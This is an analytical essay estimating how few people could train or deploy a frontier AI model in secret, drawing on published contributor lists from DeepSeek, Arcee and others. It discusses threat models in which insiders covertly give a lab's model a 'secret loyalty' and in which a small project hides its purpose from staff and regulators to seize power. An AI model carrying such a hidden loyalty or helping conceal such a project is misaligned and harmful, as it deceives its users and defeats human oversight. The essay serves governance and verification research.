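# How few people could train and deploy a frontier AI model in secret

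## What has to be counted, and for which kind of secret project

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Few organisations can build one, and the public generally knows who they are. A covert project is an effort to train or deploy an AI model while hiding its existence or purpose from the public, from regulators or from most of the organisation that hosts it. Estimates of how many people such a project would need range from fewer than ten to many hundreds. Part of that range reflects real disagreement, but a good deal of it arises because people count different things, for different kinds of project.

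The number of people matters because anyone who learns what a covert project is for may refuse to help, obstruct the work or report it. The project can try to keep out suspected objectors, but the skills needed to advance the frontier are rare, as Scher observed in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), so it loses skill whenever it turns away a capable person. A project that needs six people can be selective in a way that one needing six hundred cannot. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, argues that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Headcount is a rough measure of how much of that check a covert project would still face.

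### How developers make a model and run it

Developers begin by collecting text, code and other data, mostly from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful content, then convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. Increasingly, they also generate data with existing models. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which documented its methods in unusual detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026), produced about 10 trillion tokens this way (a token is a word or a fragment of one). This stage requires data engineers, specialists who can judge quality, and often a large outside workforce to label examples.

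The next stage is pre-training, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across all that data. For a leading model, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts. Researchers choose the model's design, engineers write the software that spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, and somebody has to watch the run and repair it when it fails. Much of the thinking happens before the run. The K2 Team, for example, settled its main choices through small experiments before it started the large runs, because pre-training uses most of the computing power.

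Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little sense of what a user wants. Post-training makes it useful through examples and reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's attempts at a task and adjust it towards the attempts that score well. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and merged them into one. All of that model's post-training took 13.3 days of machine time, but this figure is a poor guide to the labour because it leaves out data preparation and the experiments between runs. A better guide is Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released in November 2024. Nathan Lambert, who worked on it, wrote in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that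 it had more than 20 authors, was the team's focus for about four months, and required testing roughly 1,000 versions of models. Lambert thinks curating data probably took most of the hours, since watching over chips is largely idle time.

Evaluation, which means testing a model's abilities and faults, happens alongside all of this and needs people who can build tests and interpret the results. The remaining work is inference, which means running the trained model to get answers or work from it. Engineers tune the model so that each answer costs less, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and keep the service up.

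Some developers publish lists of staff by function, which roughly show the proportions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026) credits 36 people for a base model: 17 for data and model development, eight for evaluation and analysis, eight for the model's architecture and three for inference infrastructure. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names 43 people for a South Korean model: 20 for data, 18 for model engineering, two for computing infrastructure and three for business and compliance. Neither list has a category for the people who run the building, its power and its cooling.

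### Three cases

A covert project need not go through every stage, and its size depends most on which ones it can skip. Most of the projects that writers on the subject have in mind fit one of three cases.

In Case A, a lab builds a model openly, and a few insiders change how it behaves without telling the rest. The best-known example is what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, where the model appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for somebody else. Case A does not need its own pre-training run. Many versions would involve only post-training, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, defines as any training run after a model's pre-training. In April 2025 Forethought judged that training a model to deceive its users took a great deal of technical effort, that the resulting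 deception was basic and easy to discover, and that nobody could easily slip a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. That judgement is now twenty months old, and Forethought expected it to become less true as AI systems took over more of the development work.

Case B is catch-up training on computing power that already exists. The project trains its own model, but only to a level others have already reached, using known methods and chips that are already installed. The cost of this falls quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, which compounds to a factor of more than 20 over three years. It puts the price of repeating a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars at single-digit millions in 2026. It concludes that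 a determined state can always build last year's model, which is useful but behind whatever its rivals may have. Catching up also takes less thought. "Just finding out someone else did something — it becomes immensely easier," the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said, as quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*.

Soofi S, a German and English base model, is a public project that closely resembles Case B. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the project from end to end. The team reused an openly published design from the chip company Nvidia without modification. It rented up to 512 chips in a Munich data centre that Deutsche Telekom operates, and the run lasted from 24 March to 13 May 2026. Soofi S is a mid-sized model, well short of the frontier, so it shows the kind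 of work that catch-up training involves but probably understates the amount.

Case C is a model that pushes the frontier, trained in a data centre built for it. Known methods are no longer enough, so the project has to do research. That takes large experiments as well as clever people because, as Scher notes, many ideas that do well in small tests work poorly at scale. Lambert's rule of thumb in Interconnects is that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating thoroughly documented work. He gives no measurement to support the figure and was discussing post-training, but few people in the field would dispute that frontier work takes more. Case C also costs far more money than Cases A and B. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and projects one to three billion per model by late 2027. In the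 extreme version, a national project of the United States, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that computing power could reach the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. Building and supplying the site would also require whole trades that Cases A and B never employ.

Scher, who is concerned with governments checking on one another after an agreement to halt frontier research, considers three groups that might attempt a secret project. They are covert states that are very good at security and may have secret data centres; established AI companies, which are known to the authorities and generally law-abiding; and rogue academics or other poorly funded researchers, whom he expects to make progress slowly if at all. Forethought focuses on people inside institutions, and worries most about the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.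 Case A fits these people because it requires access to a lab's own models. States and established companies could attempt Case B. Case C is realistic only for a state or one of the richest companies. The small rogue group common in popular versions of the worry is the hardest to place, because it has no inside access for Case A and would struggle to get enough chips for a frontier-level Case B.

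### Whom to count

Even with the case fixed, "how many people" can mean several things.

The narrowest count is the core team, the people who work on the model full time and make its technical decisions. Total staff also includes everyone else whose work the project depends on. At leading AI companies, total staff is much larger than the core team. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the core language-modelling teams stay small as the companies grow, and that most employees work on something other than modelling. He adds that the group that makes the final decisions on design and data seems impossible to enlarge, while teams that acquire data or write evaluations can grow easily. A covert project with no public product would not need sales or customer support staff, so a company's payroll is a poor guide to how many people such a project would need.

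Soofi S shows how hard it is to decide whom to count. Droste and colleagues list 31 people: a core team of 11, three technical leads, five contributors and 12 advisers. Technical leads presumably make technical decisions, so 14 is a fairer figure for the core than 11. But 31 is too small for the total staff, because it omits the Deutsche Telekom employees who kept the data centre running, and the training run would stop if they stopped work. It also omits the Nvidia engineers behind the design and the training software, which is reasonable because they did that work for anyone to use, and a later project can use it without involving them.

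A secret project has witting staff, who know what it is for, and unwitting staff, who do necessary work without knowing. Which group someone belongs to has little to do with skill or rank. An executive who approves the budget may know everything and write no code, while an engineer who repairs the training software every week may believe that the model is an ordinary product. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, but only a small circle of them knew that it was building the first atomic bomb. Of the three cases, Case A has the highest ratio of unwitting to witting staff, because the alteration depends on the work of everyone who helped to build the lab's model in good faith. Three witting people might rely on the work of a thousand unwitting ones, some of whom are well placed to notice that something is wrong.

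The number of people working on a project at one time differs from the number who work on it over its life. By the time Baek and colleagues published their report, five of the 43 people on it had changed affiliation. Someone who leaves no longer supplies labour but still knows the secret, and their replacement has to learn it too. Part-time work has a similar effect, since two people at half time do the work of one but both know the secret.

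The last distinction, between the minimum possible and the number actually used, causes the most trouble. Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors, yet Lambert estimates in Interconnects that two to four focused engineers could apply the same kind of methods once someone had worked them out. Developers put more people on a model than it needs because they want it sooner, want to try several ideas at once, or have the staff available. So if a team of 30 succeeds, that is good evidence that 30 people can be enough, given the same chips and borrowed tools, but no evidence that 15 would have failed. A team of the minimum size also has nobody to spare when someone falls ill or resigns. The minimum depends on the host's rules as much as on the technology. Forethought recommends that labs divide development among separate teams and have several people review all the code that goes into a model. In a lab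 that did both, a Case A alteration that two engineers could technically carry out might need the cooperation of six.

To compare the definitions, suppose a company trains a Case B model in secret over ten months. Eight researchers and engineers do the technical work full time and two executives approve the spending. All ten know the model's purpose. Six technicians look after the chips and 20 contractors write and grade training examples, but none of them know what the model is for. Halfway through, newcomers replace three of the eight researchers and engineers and ten of the contractors. Afterwards, the leaders conclude that five good engineers could have done the same technical work more slowly.

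| What someone might mean by "how many people" | Answer |
|---|---|
| Smallest core team that could have done it | 5 |
| Core team at any one time | 8 |
| Witting staff at any one time | 10 |
| Witting staff over the whole project | 13 |
| Total staff at any one time | 36 |
| Total staff over the whole project | 49 |

Every figure in the table is correct, though the largest is almost ten times the smallest. Someone estimating how fast the project could move would use the count of eight. To estimate the chance that an objector comes forward, they would start with the 13 and also ask how many of the 36 others could work out for themselves what they were helping to build.

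## Counting people from the contributor lists of large labs

AI companies rarely disclose how many people built a particular model. The closest thing to a public record is the contributor list in the model's technical report. Interpreting the number of names takes more work than counting them. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best example because it sorts its contributors by role in most of its main reports, and two outside studies have traced who its authors are.

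### DeepSeek's lists, counted by role

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. In the company's own tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best closed models of the time, so the team that built it came close to the frontier. An appendix to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 150 people under research and engineering, 31 under data annotation (labelling and writing training examples) and 18 under business and compliance. Two people appear under two roles, so the 199 entries cover 197 people. Asterisks mark ten of the 150 as having left, so at most 140 of them were still at the company when the report came out.

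Press counts are less reliable than the appendix. Jiang's *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'* gave the right numbers for V3, 150 and 31, but described the 31 annotators as data automation researchers. Counting them as researchers would overstate the technical team by a fifth. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* put the total for V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, at nearly 300. The appendix to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 318 entries, 270 under research and engineering and 48 under business and compliance. One name occurs twice among the 270, with the same role both times, so the entries probably belong to two people who share a name.

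V4's list has no annotators, but DeepSeek had not stopped using them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) still listed a data annotation group in December 2025, and V4 lists three of V3's annotators under business and compliance. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) listed seven of V3's annotators there, along with six people whom V4 had classed as technical. Either those six changed jobs within five months or DeepSeek applies its labels loosely. In both cases, comparing one category across several reports can mislead.

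The V4.1-Flash list is also far longer, with 591 names, of which 465 are under research and engineering and 126 under business and compliance. The technical list grew by 72% in five months, although the new model has about a third as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) as the largest version of V4, and DeepSeek writes that its post-training involved "no algorithmic innovation". Some of the growth reflects extra work, since V4.1-Flash accepts images and DeepSeek trained a new component to process them. But it is hard to believe that the smaller model needed 195 more technical people than the larger one. More likely, the company hired a lot of people and credited most of them. The length of a contributor list reflects how many people the company employs at least as closely as how hard the model was to build.

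### Narrowing the list to a core

One way to identify a lab's core staff is to look for people who contribute to paper after paper. Zegart and Johnston (2025) did this for DeepSeek at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They found 223 contributors to the five main papers that DeepSeek had published by early 2025, and traced the publications, citations and past employers of 211 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Thirty-one people, just under 14% of the 223, had worked on all five papers, and Zegart and Johnston call them the Key Team. Another 50 had worked on four papers, 64 on three, 55 on two and 22 on one (these add up to 222, one short of the total).

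For V3, the count falls from 197 people to 150 technical people, and then to the 31 in Zegart and Johnston's Key Team. The Key Team includes only people listed on all five papers, so it isn't a reliable count of the people who built V3. One of the papers covered a specialised coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and had only 39 authors. An engineer who kept V3's training run going but didn't work on the coding model would be left out, as would anyone who joined after the first paper, in January 2024. The 31 also include Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who presumably spent much of his time running the company. Counting everyone listed on at least four of the five papers raises the number to 81, though some of the extra 50 are probably annotators or business staff.

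The Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers in June 2026. They added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers and applied a stricter rule for whom to include. The pool still grew from 223 to 356, while the number of people on every paper stayed at 31. That is weaker evidence than it looks that a small, fixed core carries a growing company, because a group defined by presence on every paper can lose members as papers accumulate but can never gain any. The update really measures how many of the early staff stayed, which is still interesting because several competitors have hired from DeepSeek.

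Even the figure of 31 may be one too high. Anyone on all seven papers must be among the 31 people on the first five, and V4's list omits one of those 31, which leaves 30 at most. The stricter rule may explain the difference, or the researchers may have matched names differently, since DeepSeek gives some people's initials in one report and their full names in another. By September 2026, 27 of the original 31 were still on the V4.1-Flash list, two of them under business and compliance.

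Comparing the full lists gives a much larger group of long-term staff. Of the 150 names on V3's technical list, 128 appear with the same spelling on V4's, sixteen months later. Four others appear only as initials on V3's list and might also match. DeepSeek's stable technical staff therefore numbered well over 100, and the Key Team is the part of it that was there first and worked on everything.

DeepSeek has itself identified core contributors for some of its models, naming 18 of 194 for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and four of 39 for the coding model. Zegart and Johnston point out that this is roughly a tenth both times. A tenth of V3's list would be about 20 people. I would not rely on that figure, because R1 and the coding model both started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained, so their core teams did not have to include everyone needed for a large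 pre-training run. Single ideas can come from even fewer people. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model uses while it answers, and Jiang reports that DeepSeek singled out two employees for key innovations behind it.

Jiang's article quotes Liang as saying that mostly new graduates, or people with a year or two of work experience, fill DeepSeek's core technical roles. Zegart and Johnston found a better-established group, with a median of 249 citations per author across the pool and 501 in the Key Team. These biographical figures deserve less trust than the headcounts because OpenAlex placed some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and a health company in Florida, which suggests that it had merged different people with the same name.

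### How other developers credit people

Other developers' contributor lists vary so much in form that their totals are hard to compare. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), on a research agent from StepFun, another Chinese lab, groups people by function, with 25 for research and data, 19 for evaluation, 17 for infrastructure and six as project sponsors. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), on a coding model, lists eight core contributors, 24 other contributors, six leaders and advisers, and a corresponding author. It also lists "IQuest Coder", the project's own name, as a contributor, so counting every entry gives one person too many.

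At the other extreme, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed et al., 2026) puts Google's contributors in a single alphabetical list. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, appears between two colleagues with no indication that his role differed from theirs. Readers can count the names but can't use the list to narrow that count to people who did a particular kind of work.

| Model or project | Names credited | Technical names | Core marked by the developer |
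|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 197 | 150 | none |
| OpenAI's o1 system card, December 2024 | 265 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 194 | – | 18 |
| Step-DeepResearch, December 2025 | 67 | 61 | none |
| IQuest-Coder-V1, March 2026 | 39 | 32 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | 318 | 270 | none |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 591 | 465 | none |

The figures for o1 and R1 come from Zegart and Johnston, and a dash means that they give no number. The o1 system card is a safety document, so its 265 authors may include people who only tested the model and leave out people who trained it. The two shortest lists are for Step-DeepResearch, an agent for research tasks, and IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model. Neither team was trying to match the best general-purpose models, so the table is not evidence that 40 people can do what DeepSeek did with 150. That evidence would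 have to come from small teams that trained large general models, such as the one at the American company Arcee.

### Who should not be on the list, and who is missing

Some people on contributor lists probably did little of the technical work. StepFun's six sponsors and the six leaders and advisers on IQuest-Coder-V1, for example, may have secured money or settled disputes. A covert project would need somebody to do those jobs, but a team of 60 or fewer would be unlikely to need six people for them.

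Part-time work inflates the lists further. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 with 197 names and R1 in January 2025 with 194, and many of the same people are on both. They cannot all have worked full time on both models. Adding the lists would suggest a workforce of nearly 400, but the company's five main papers had 223 contributors between them.

Commercial work also inflates the lists. DeepSeek's business and compliance staff grew from 18 names to 48 to 126 over the three reports, and a project with no customers would need few of them. Some of the technical work would also be largely unnecessary for such a project. For V4, DeepSeek compared its model with Google's on 3,170 practical writing tasks in Chinese, including advertisements, speeches and messages of congratulation, and on 2,837 creative ones, including fan fiction. Much of the engineering in V4.1-Flash went into making the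 model cheap to serve to large numbers of users over long sessions. A covert project running its model for a few dozen people could skip most of that engineering, but one that wanted to run thousands of copies at once could not.

It is harder to tell how many people the lists leave out. DeepSeek's first main paper, from January 2024, gives some idea of the scale. It had 86 authors, and DeepSeek separately acknowledged 53 other people: 36 annotators, eight business staff, seven compliance staff and two designers. Counting them raises the total by more than 60%. Forty of the 53 became authors on later papers, so part of the apparent growth between DeepSeek's first and second papers was only a change in who counted as an author. For V4, the company thanks one tester by name and an unspecified number of "other testers".

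The list omits all outside suppliers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, but the list includes nobody from Nvidia or the firms that built the network equipment. It also omits the outside researchers who published Muon, the method DeepSeek used to adjust V4's parameters during training. Leaving these people out matters little for Cases A and B, for the same reason as with the Nvidia engineers behind Soofi S. It matters more for Case C, because a project that builds a new data centre needs its suppliers' cooperation during the work. DeepSeek's categories also leave out the people who keep the power and cooling running.

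### Turning names into staff effort

To estimate what a project cost or how fast it could go, researchers convert names into full-time equivalents, each equal to the work of one person employed full time. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) did this with the published credits for four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated the number of full-time equivalents for each model, then multiplied by the length of development and by pay, including company shares. Staff accounted for between 29% and 49% of the cost of developing the models. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are dated, but the method still works.

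The calculation is simple:

staff effort = number of people × share of their time × length of the project

The estimate for V3 depends heavily on how much of their time people gave to the project. About seven months passed between DeepSeek's V2 paper, in May 2024, and V3. If all 150 technical people had worked on nothing else for that time, the effort would have been about 88 person-years. If 31 of them worked full time and the other 119 gave a third of their time, the total falls to about 41 person-years, or about 25 if the 119 gave only a tenth. DeepSeek has not published how its staff divided their time, so the contributor list alone is not enough to determine which estimate is closest.

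At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, these figures come to between $5 million and $18 million. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per chip. This well-known figure covers only that run, and DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. Even on the lowest estimate, the people cost about as much as the final training run.

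For secrecy, each part-time worker counts as one person. In the middle version of the V3 example, 119 part-time people do the work of about 40 full-time staff, but any of the 119 who knew the project's purpose could object or report it. A covert project would therefore have a reason to use fewer people for more of their time, even if that slowed the work.

### What the lists can bound

V3's contributor list shows that 150 technical people were enough in 2024 to train a model close to the frontier, given about 2,000 chips, the company's earlier models and a good deal of published research. The smallest team that could have done it was probably smaller, because many of the 150 had other work and ten had left by the time the report came out. Fewer people should be enough to repeat the work now, since DeepSeek has published its methods and released the model. The upper limit for a model at today's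 frontier is much less certain, because DeepSeek judged V4 to be three to six months behind the best models, and the leading American labs do not publish lists that would allow the same count.

None of these lists gives the minimum number of people needed. The 31 people named on all five papers did not build V3 by themselves, and the 18 core contributors to R1 started from V3 and had 176 colleagues to help them. The lists also don't show how many people understood the whole project. DeepSeek had no reason to hide V3's purpose from its own staff, so all 197 people presumably knew they were building a language model. The number that a secret project would have had to tell depends on how it divided the work, which an alphabetical list of names doesn't show.

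## What the smallest successful teams show

DeepSeek credited 150 technical people on V3, but we can't tell from its list whether 30 would have been enough. Organisations that never had 150 people to put on a model provide better evidence. The best documented is Arcee, a San Francisco company of about 30 people, which released a general-purpose model with 400 billion parameters, called Trinity Large, in January 2026. Arcee trained it on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, which are newer and faster than the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3.

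### Arcee's thirteen people and the other 53

Arcee had done little pre-training before Trinity Large. Since 2023 it had mostly adapted other companies' open models for business customers, using 64 chips. In July 2025 it released its own first model, with 4.5 billion parameters, and immediately decided to build Trinity Large, which is nearly 90 times the size. Lucas Atkins, its chief technology officer, described the next six months to Nathan Lambert in an interview for Interconnects. The team spent about two months choosing a design. It trained a 26-billion-parameter model to find problems while they were still easy to fix, and a 6-billion-parameter one because it had computing time left over. Pre-training Trinity Large took 33 days, according to VentureBeat. Arcee dropped most of its customer work during these months because that work needed the same researchers.

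VentureBeat put the cost of the run at about $20 million, for a company with a little under $50 million in total capital. Arcee said, in a statement reprinted by Interconnects, that the $20 million paid for four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage. Arcee's version is more plausible. The run used 2,048 chips for 33 days, or about 1.6 million chip-hours, so spending $20 million on it alone would mean paying more than $12 per chip-hour. DeepSeek assumed $2 per chip-hour when it estimated the cost of V3, and a B300 costs more to rent than DeepSeek's older chips, but hardly six times as much.

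Lambert asked how many people spent most of their time on the model, and Atkins answered that thirteen at Arcee worked on it every day. Lambert said a serious modelling effort needs about that many. But the thirteen include only Arcee's own staff. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) also credits staff at two partners: Prime Intellect, which managed the chips, and DatologyAI, which prepared the data.

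| Whom one counts | People |
|---|---|
| Arcee staff working on the model every day | 13 |
| Arcee staff among the main authors | 16 |
| All Arcee staff with a credit | 29 |
| Arcee and Prime Intellect | 36 |
| Arcee, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI | 66 |

The 29 must be nearly everyone at Arcee, so some of them probably worked on sales, finance or the website. Arcee's partners are harder to leave out of the count. DatologyAI prepared all the pre-training data and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it, mostly by having models rewrite web pages into clearer or denser text. Atkins called the partnership almost an extension of Arcee's research team. Sirovatka and Jaghouar, who are listed first on the report, work for Prime Intellect, which also wrote the software that Arcee used for reinforcement learning.

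The staff-effort formula used for V3 gives a rough total for Trinity Large. Thirteen people working full time for six months contribute 6.5 person-years. If the other 53 gave a third of their time, the total rises to about 15 person-years, and if they gave a tenth, to about nine. The same two assumptions gave 41 and 25 person-years for V3. Trinity Large took perhaps a third as much labour, although this slightly understates the work involved because DatologyAI had built its methods and some of its data before the project began.

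How much of this outside help a covert project would need depends on how good a model it wanted. Lambert pointed out that another team could download the best open dataset instead of hiring a partner. He expected that to produce a somewhat worse model, partly because open datasets don't yet contain enough text. Getting better data in effect took the 30 people at DatologyAI. A project that wanted their help would have trouble hiding everything from them, because people who work that closely with the modelling team know that somebody is training a large model, even if they don't know what it is for.

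### What a thin team gives up

Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to four of them. As a result, only 13 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are used for any one token. This saves a great deal of computing, but the router can start sending most tokens to the same few experts while the rest learn nothing.

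That is what went wrong in the first attempts. Atkins said that training looked normal until about a trillion tokens, when the experts began to collapse, and that the first ten days were the bad ones. Sirovatka and colleagues describe trying targeted remedies, such as a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the model after each batch of data). Each remedy helped for a while and then the same failure came back. Short of time, the team made six changes at once:

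1. A new method for balancing the load between experts, which the team had tested only briefly and at very small scale.
2. A more precise number format for some of the calculations.
3. A small penalty, called z-loss, to stop the model's raw output scores from growing too large.
4. Another small penalty for uneven use of the experts within a single passage.
5. Six ordinary layers before the first layer of experts, instead of three.
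6. A mask to stop the model from drawing on an unrelated document that happened to sit in the same training sequence.

The next run was stable. Nobody knows which change made it so, because the team had no time for ablations, which are controlled runs that switch off one change at a time. The run began with only five of the six changes in effect, because a bug had set the z-loss penalty to zero. When the scores kept growing, the team added the penalty partway through, at a hundredth of the planned strength because larger values destabilised the model.

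A larger team might have handled this better, but staffing was only part of the problem. At the run's average speed, the whole cluster took about two days to process a trillion tokens. Testing six changes one by one at full scale, each for long enough to reach the point of failure, would have used nearly twelve days of a 33-day schedule, however many people Arcee employed. More people could have tested the new balancing method properly on the smaller models beforehand. Arcee got a working model without learning which changes had fixed the failure, so it would have had less to go on if the failure had returned a third time.

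The team also left out things it would have liked to include. Atkins said it dropped two known efficiency techniques because it was already changing so much at once. Three days before post-training began, one researcher had a promising way to stop the model from forgetting earlier skills, but Atkins left it out because it was untested. Post-training was brief because pre-training had taken most of the cluster time, and Sirovatka and colleagues call the released version preliminary.

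Arcee is also one of the teams that succeeded. A company of 30 is unlikely to publish a technical report about a run that used up its money and collapsed, so nobody knows how many teams of thirteen have tried and failed. Arcee admitted in its announcement that it had no guarantee of success and no money for endless retries. Thirteen people with two capable partners can be enough, but Arcee's success doesn't show how often they would be.

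Other small teams list similar numbers of people, from 31 for Soofi S to 43 for A.X K2. Lambert told Atkins that the team at Ant, the Chinese company behind the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, also took about six months to get from basic modelling to a very large mixture-of-experts model. He gave no headcount for Ant, so this supports Arcee's timetable but not its team size.

### OpenAI's "five to ten people"

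The lowest well-known figure comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released a conversation about GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in which Alex Paino, who helped build it, estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4. He cited GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's ability that OpenAI had trained using much of the results of the GPT-4.5 research programme. Windows Central quoted him as saying that this run "took a much smaller number of people".

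People often compare this estimate with another number from the same recording, "hundreds of people". Accounts differ on which model that phrase described, but it was probably GPT-4.5, the subject of the conversation. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes, quotes a speaker as saying that GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), an unsigned write-up, also ties the phrase to GPT-4.5 and attributes it to Paino. The two sources word the quote differently, and neither is as good as a full transcript. If they are right about the model, the numbers describe different jobs, since hundreds of people built a new and much larger model and the estimate of ten is for rebuilding an old one. If the phrase described GPT-4, OpenAI was saying that a job that once took hundreds of people now takes ten.

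Paino's estimate was for pre-training, so it probably excludes post-training and the people who prepare examples for it. It must exclude the people who run the data centre. It assumes OpenAI's staff and software, which is a large assumption because some of those staff had already trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It is also only an estimate, since OpenAI did not give the size of the GPT-4o team. Still, Paino was in a good position to judge. Arcee's thirteen people, who were new to the work and had partners for data and computing, matched or beat GPT-4's level. Paino's figure of five to ten veterans with everything in place is therefore believable.

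### Why repetition takes fewer people

A team that repeats known work can skip many experiments and doesn't need the people who would have run them. Arcee spent most of its two months of design work reading other labs' papers and choosing methods that a reputable team had already used. It adapted DeepSeek's approach to balancing experts. It chose Muon, the training method that DeepSeek later used for V4, partly because the Chinese lab Moonshot had just trained its large Kimi model that way. Lambert said the Allen Institute for AI, where he worked, would have wanted serious experiments of its own before taking that risk. Atkins conceded that nobody had published a comparison at Kimi's scale, but Kimi had at least shown that Muon could produce a good model.

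Reusing working code saves even more labour. Arcee started from TorchTitan, a free training framework, and added other public software for the most demanding calculations and for running the model. It still had to change TorchTitan substantially and search through successive versions of PyTorch, the software underneath, for one that worked well on the new chips. The team expected frequent faults because the chips were so new, so it made restarts fast and built a monitor that raised an alarm whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step. A bigger organisation might have had people watch for faults in shifts.

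A team behind the frontier can also train on the output of stronger models. Some of Arcee's post-training examples were instructions that stronger models had generated. Otherwise people would have had to write them, and a team at the frontier has no stronger model to use.

Experience is the one advantage that Arcee mostly lacked, and it had to gain some along the way. From the 4.5-billion-parameter model, the team learned that a plan can look complete on paper and still run into trouble. From the 26-billion-parameter model, it learned to do post-training on the main cluster, because moving the smaller models to its old 64 chips had caused problems. This kind of knowledge is hard to get from a paper. OpenAI's veterans already had it, which may explain much of the difference between Paino's figure of five to ten people and Arcee's thirteen. Some of the remaining difference arises because the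 two figures cover different work, since several of the thirteen presumably worked on post-training.

Lambert's account of Tülu 3 in Interconnects shows the same effect in post-training alone. Tülu 3 had 20-odd authors, but Lambert thinks two to four engineers could apply its methods, a fifth to a tenth as many people. The Tülu team had more researchers than engineers because most of the techniques were new, and Lambert says that a team using only known techniques could have a much higher proportion of engineers. Such a team would be easier to staff, since capable engineers are more common than people who can invent training methods.

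Tülu 3 also built on earlier work, including two previous versions and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and it kept between 100 and 600 chips in use throughout. Lambert names computing power as the main constraint on such projects, followed by people willing to keep grinding through experiments with new data. Two to four engineers with a dozen chips would therefore make little progress.

### Whether a small team could lead

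Trinity Large was some way behind the frontier when it came out. Arcee had aimed at GLM-4.5 Base, an open Chinese model from July 2025, and Sirovatka and colleagues report broadly similar scores. On that measure, Arcee was six months behind a model that did not lead the field. The gap is longer in a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out about 20 months before Trinity Large, in May 2024. The released version of Trinity Large scored 87.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Thompson (2024), a running log of OpenAI's models, lists GPT-4o at 88.7% and 53.6% on tests of the same names.

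This comparison is rough and probably a little harsh on Arcee. Different people ran the tests, and Arcee was still working on a version that reasons at length before it answers. Atkins said an unfinished version of that model scored about 75% on GPQA Diamond and in the mid-80s on a mathematics competition where the released version scored 24%. But OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.2 by then, and Atkins told Lambert that catching up with DeepSeek and other Chinese labs in post-training would be a major challenge for the next six months.

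| Team | People | Distance behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff retraining GPT-4, as Paino estimated | 5 to 10 | 25 months after GPT-4's release |
| Arcee and its partners, Trinity Large | 13 every day, 66 with a credit | roughly 20 months on two tests |
| DeepSeek, V4 | 270 technical names | 3 to 6 months, by its own judgement |

The table is too weak to show that each increase in staff narrows the gap by a few months. The three gaps rest on different measures, and the organisations with more people also had more chips and more money. DeepSeek might have come just as close with half the people it listed, since its lists seem to follow the size of the company. All three teams, however, were following someone else.

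The argument that a small team could lead rests mainly on how the leading labs organise themselves. Lambert reports, based on private conversations with people who run frontier labs, that their core modelling teams stay small. They do so because decisions about a model's design and data affect one another, so the people making them have to know what the others are finding, and because extra staff add noise and politics. He also warns against letting information get stuck within one team. If he is right, a covert project could keep its core team small without much loss, but would find it hard to keep that team from knowing what it was building.

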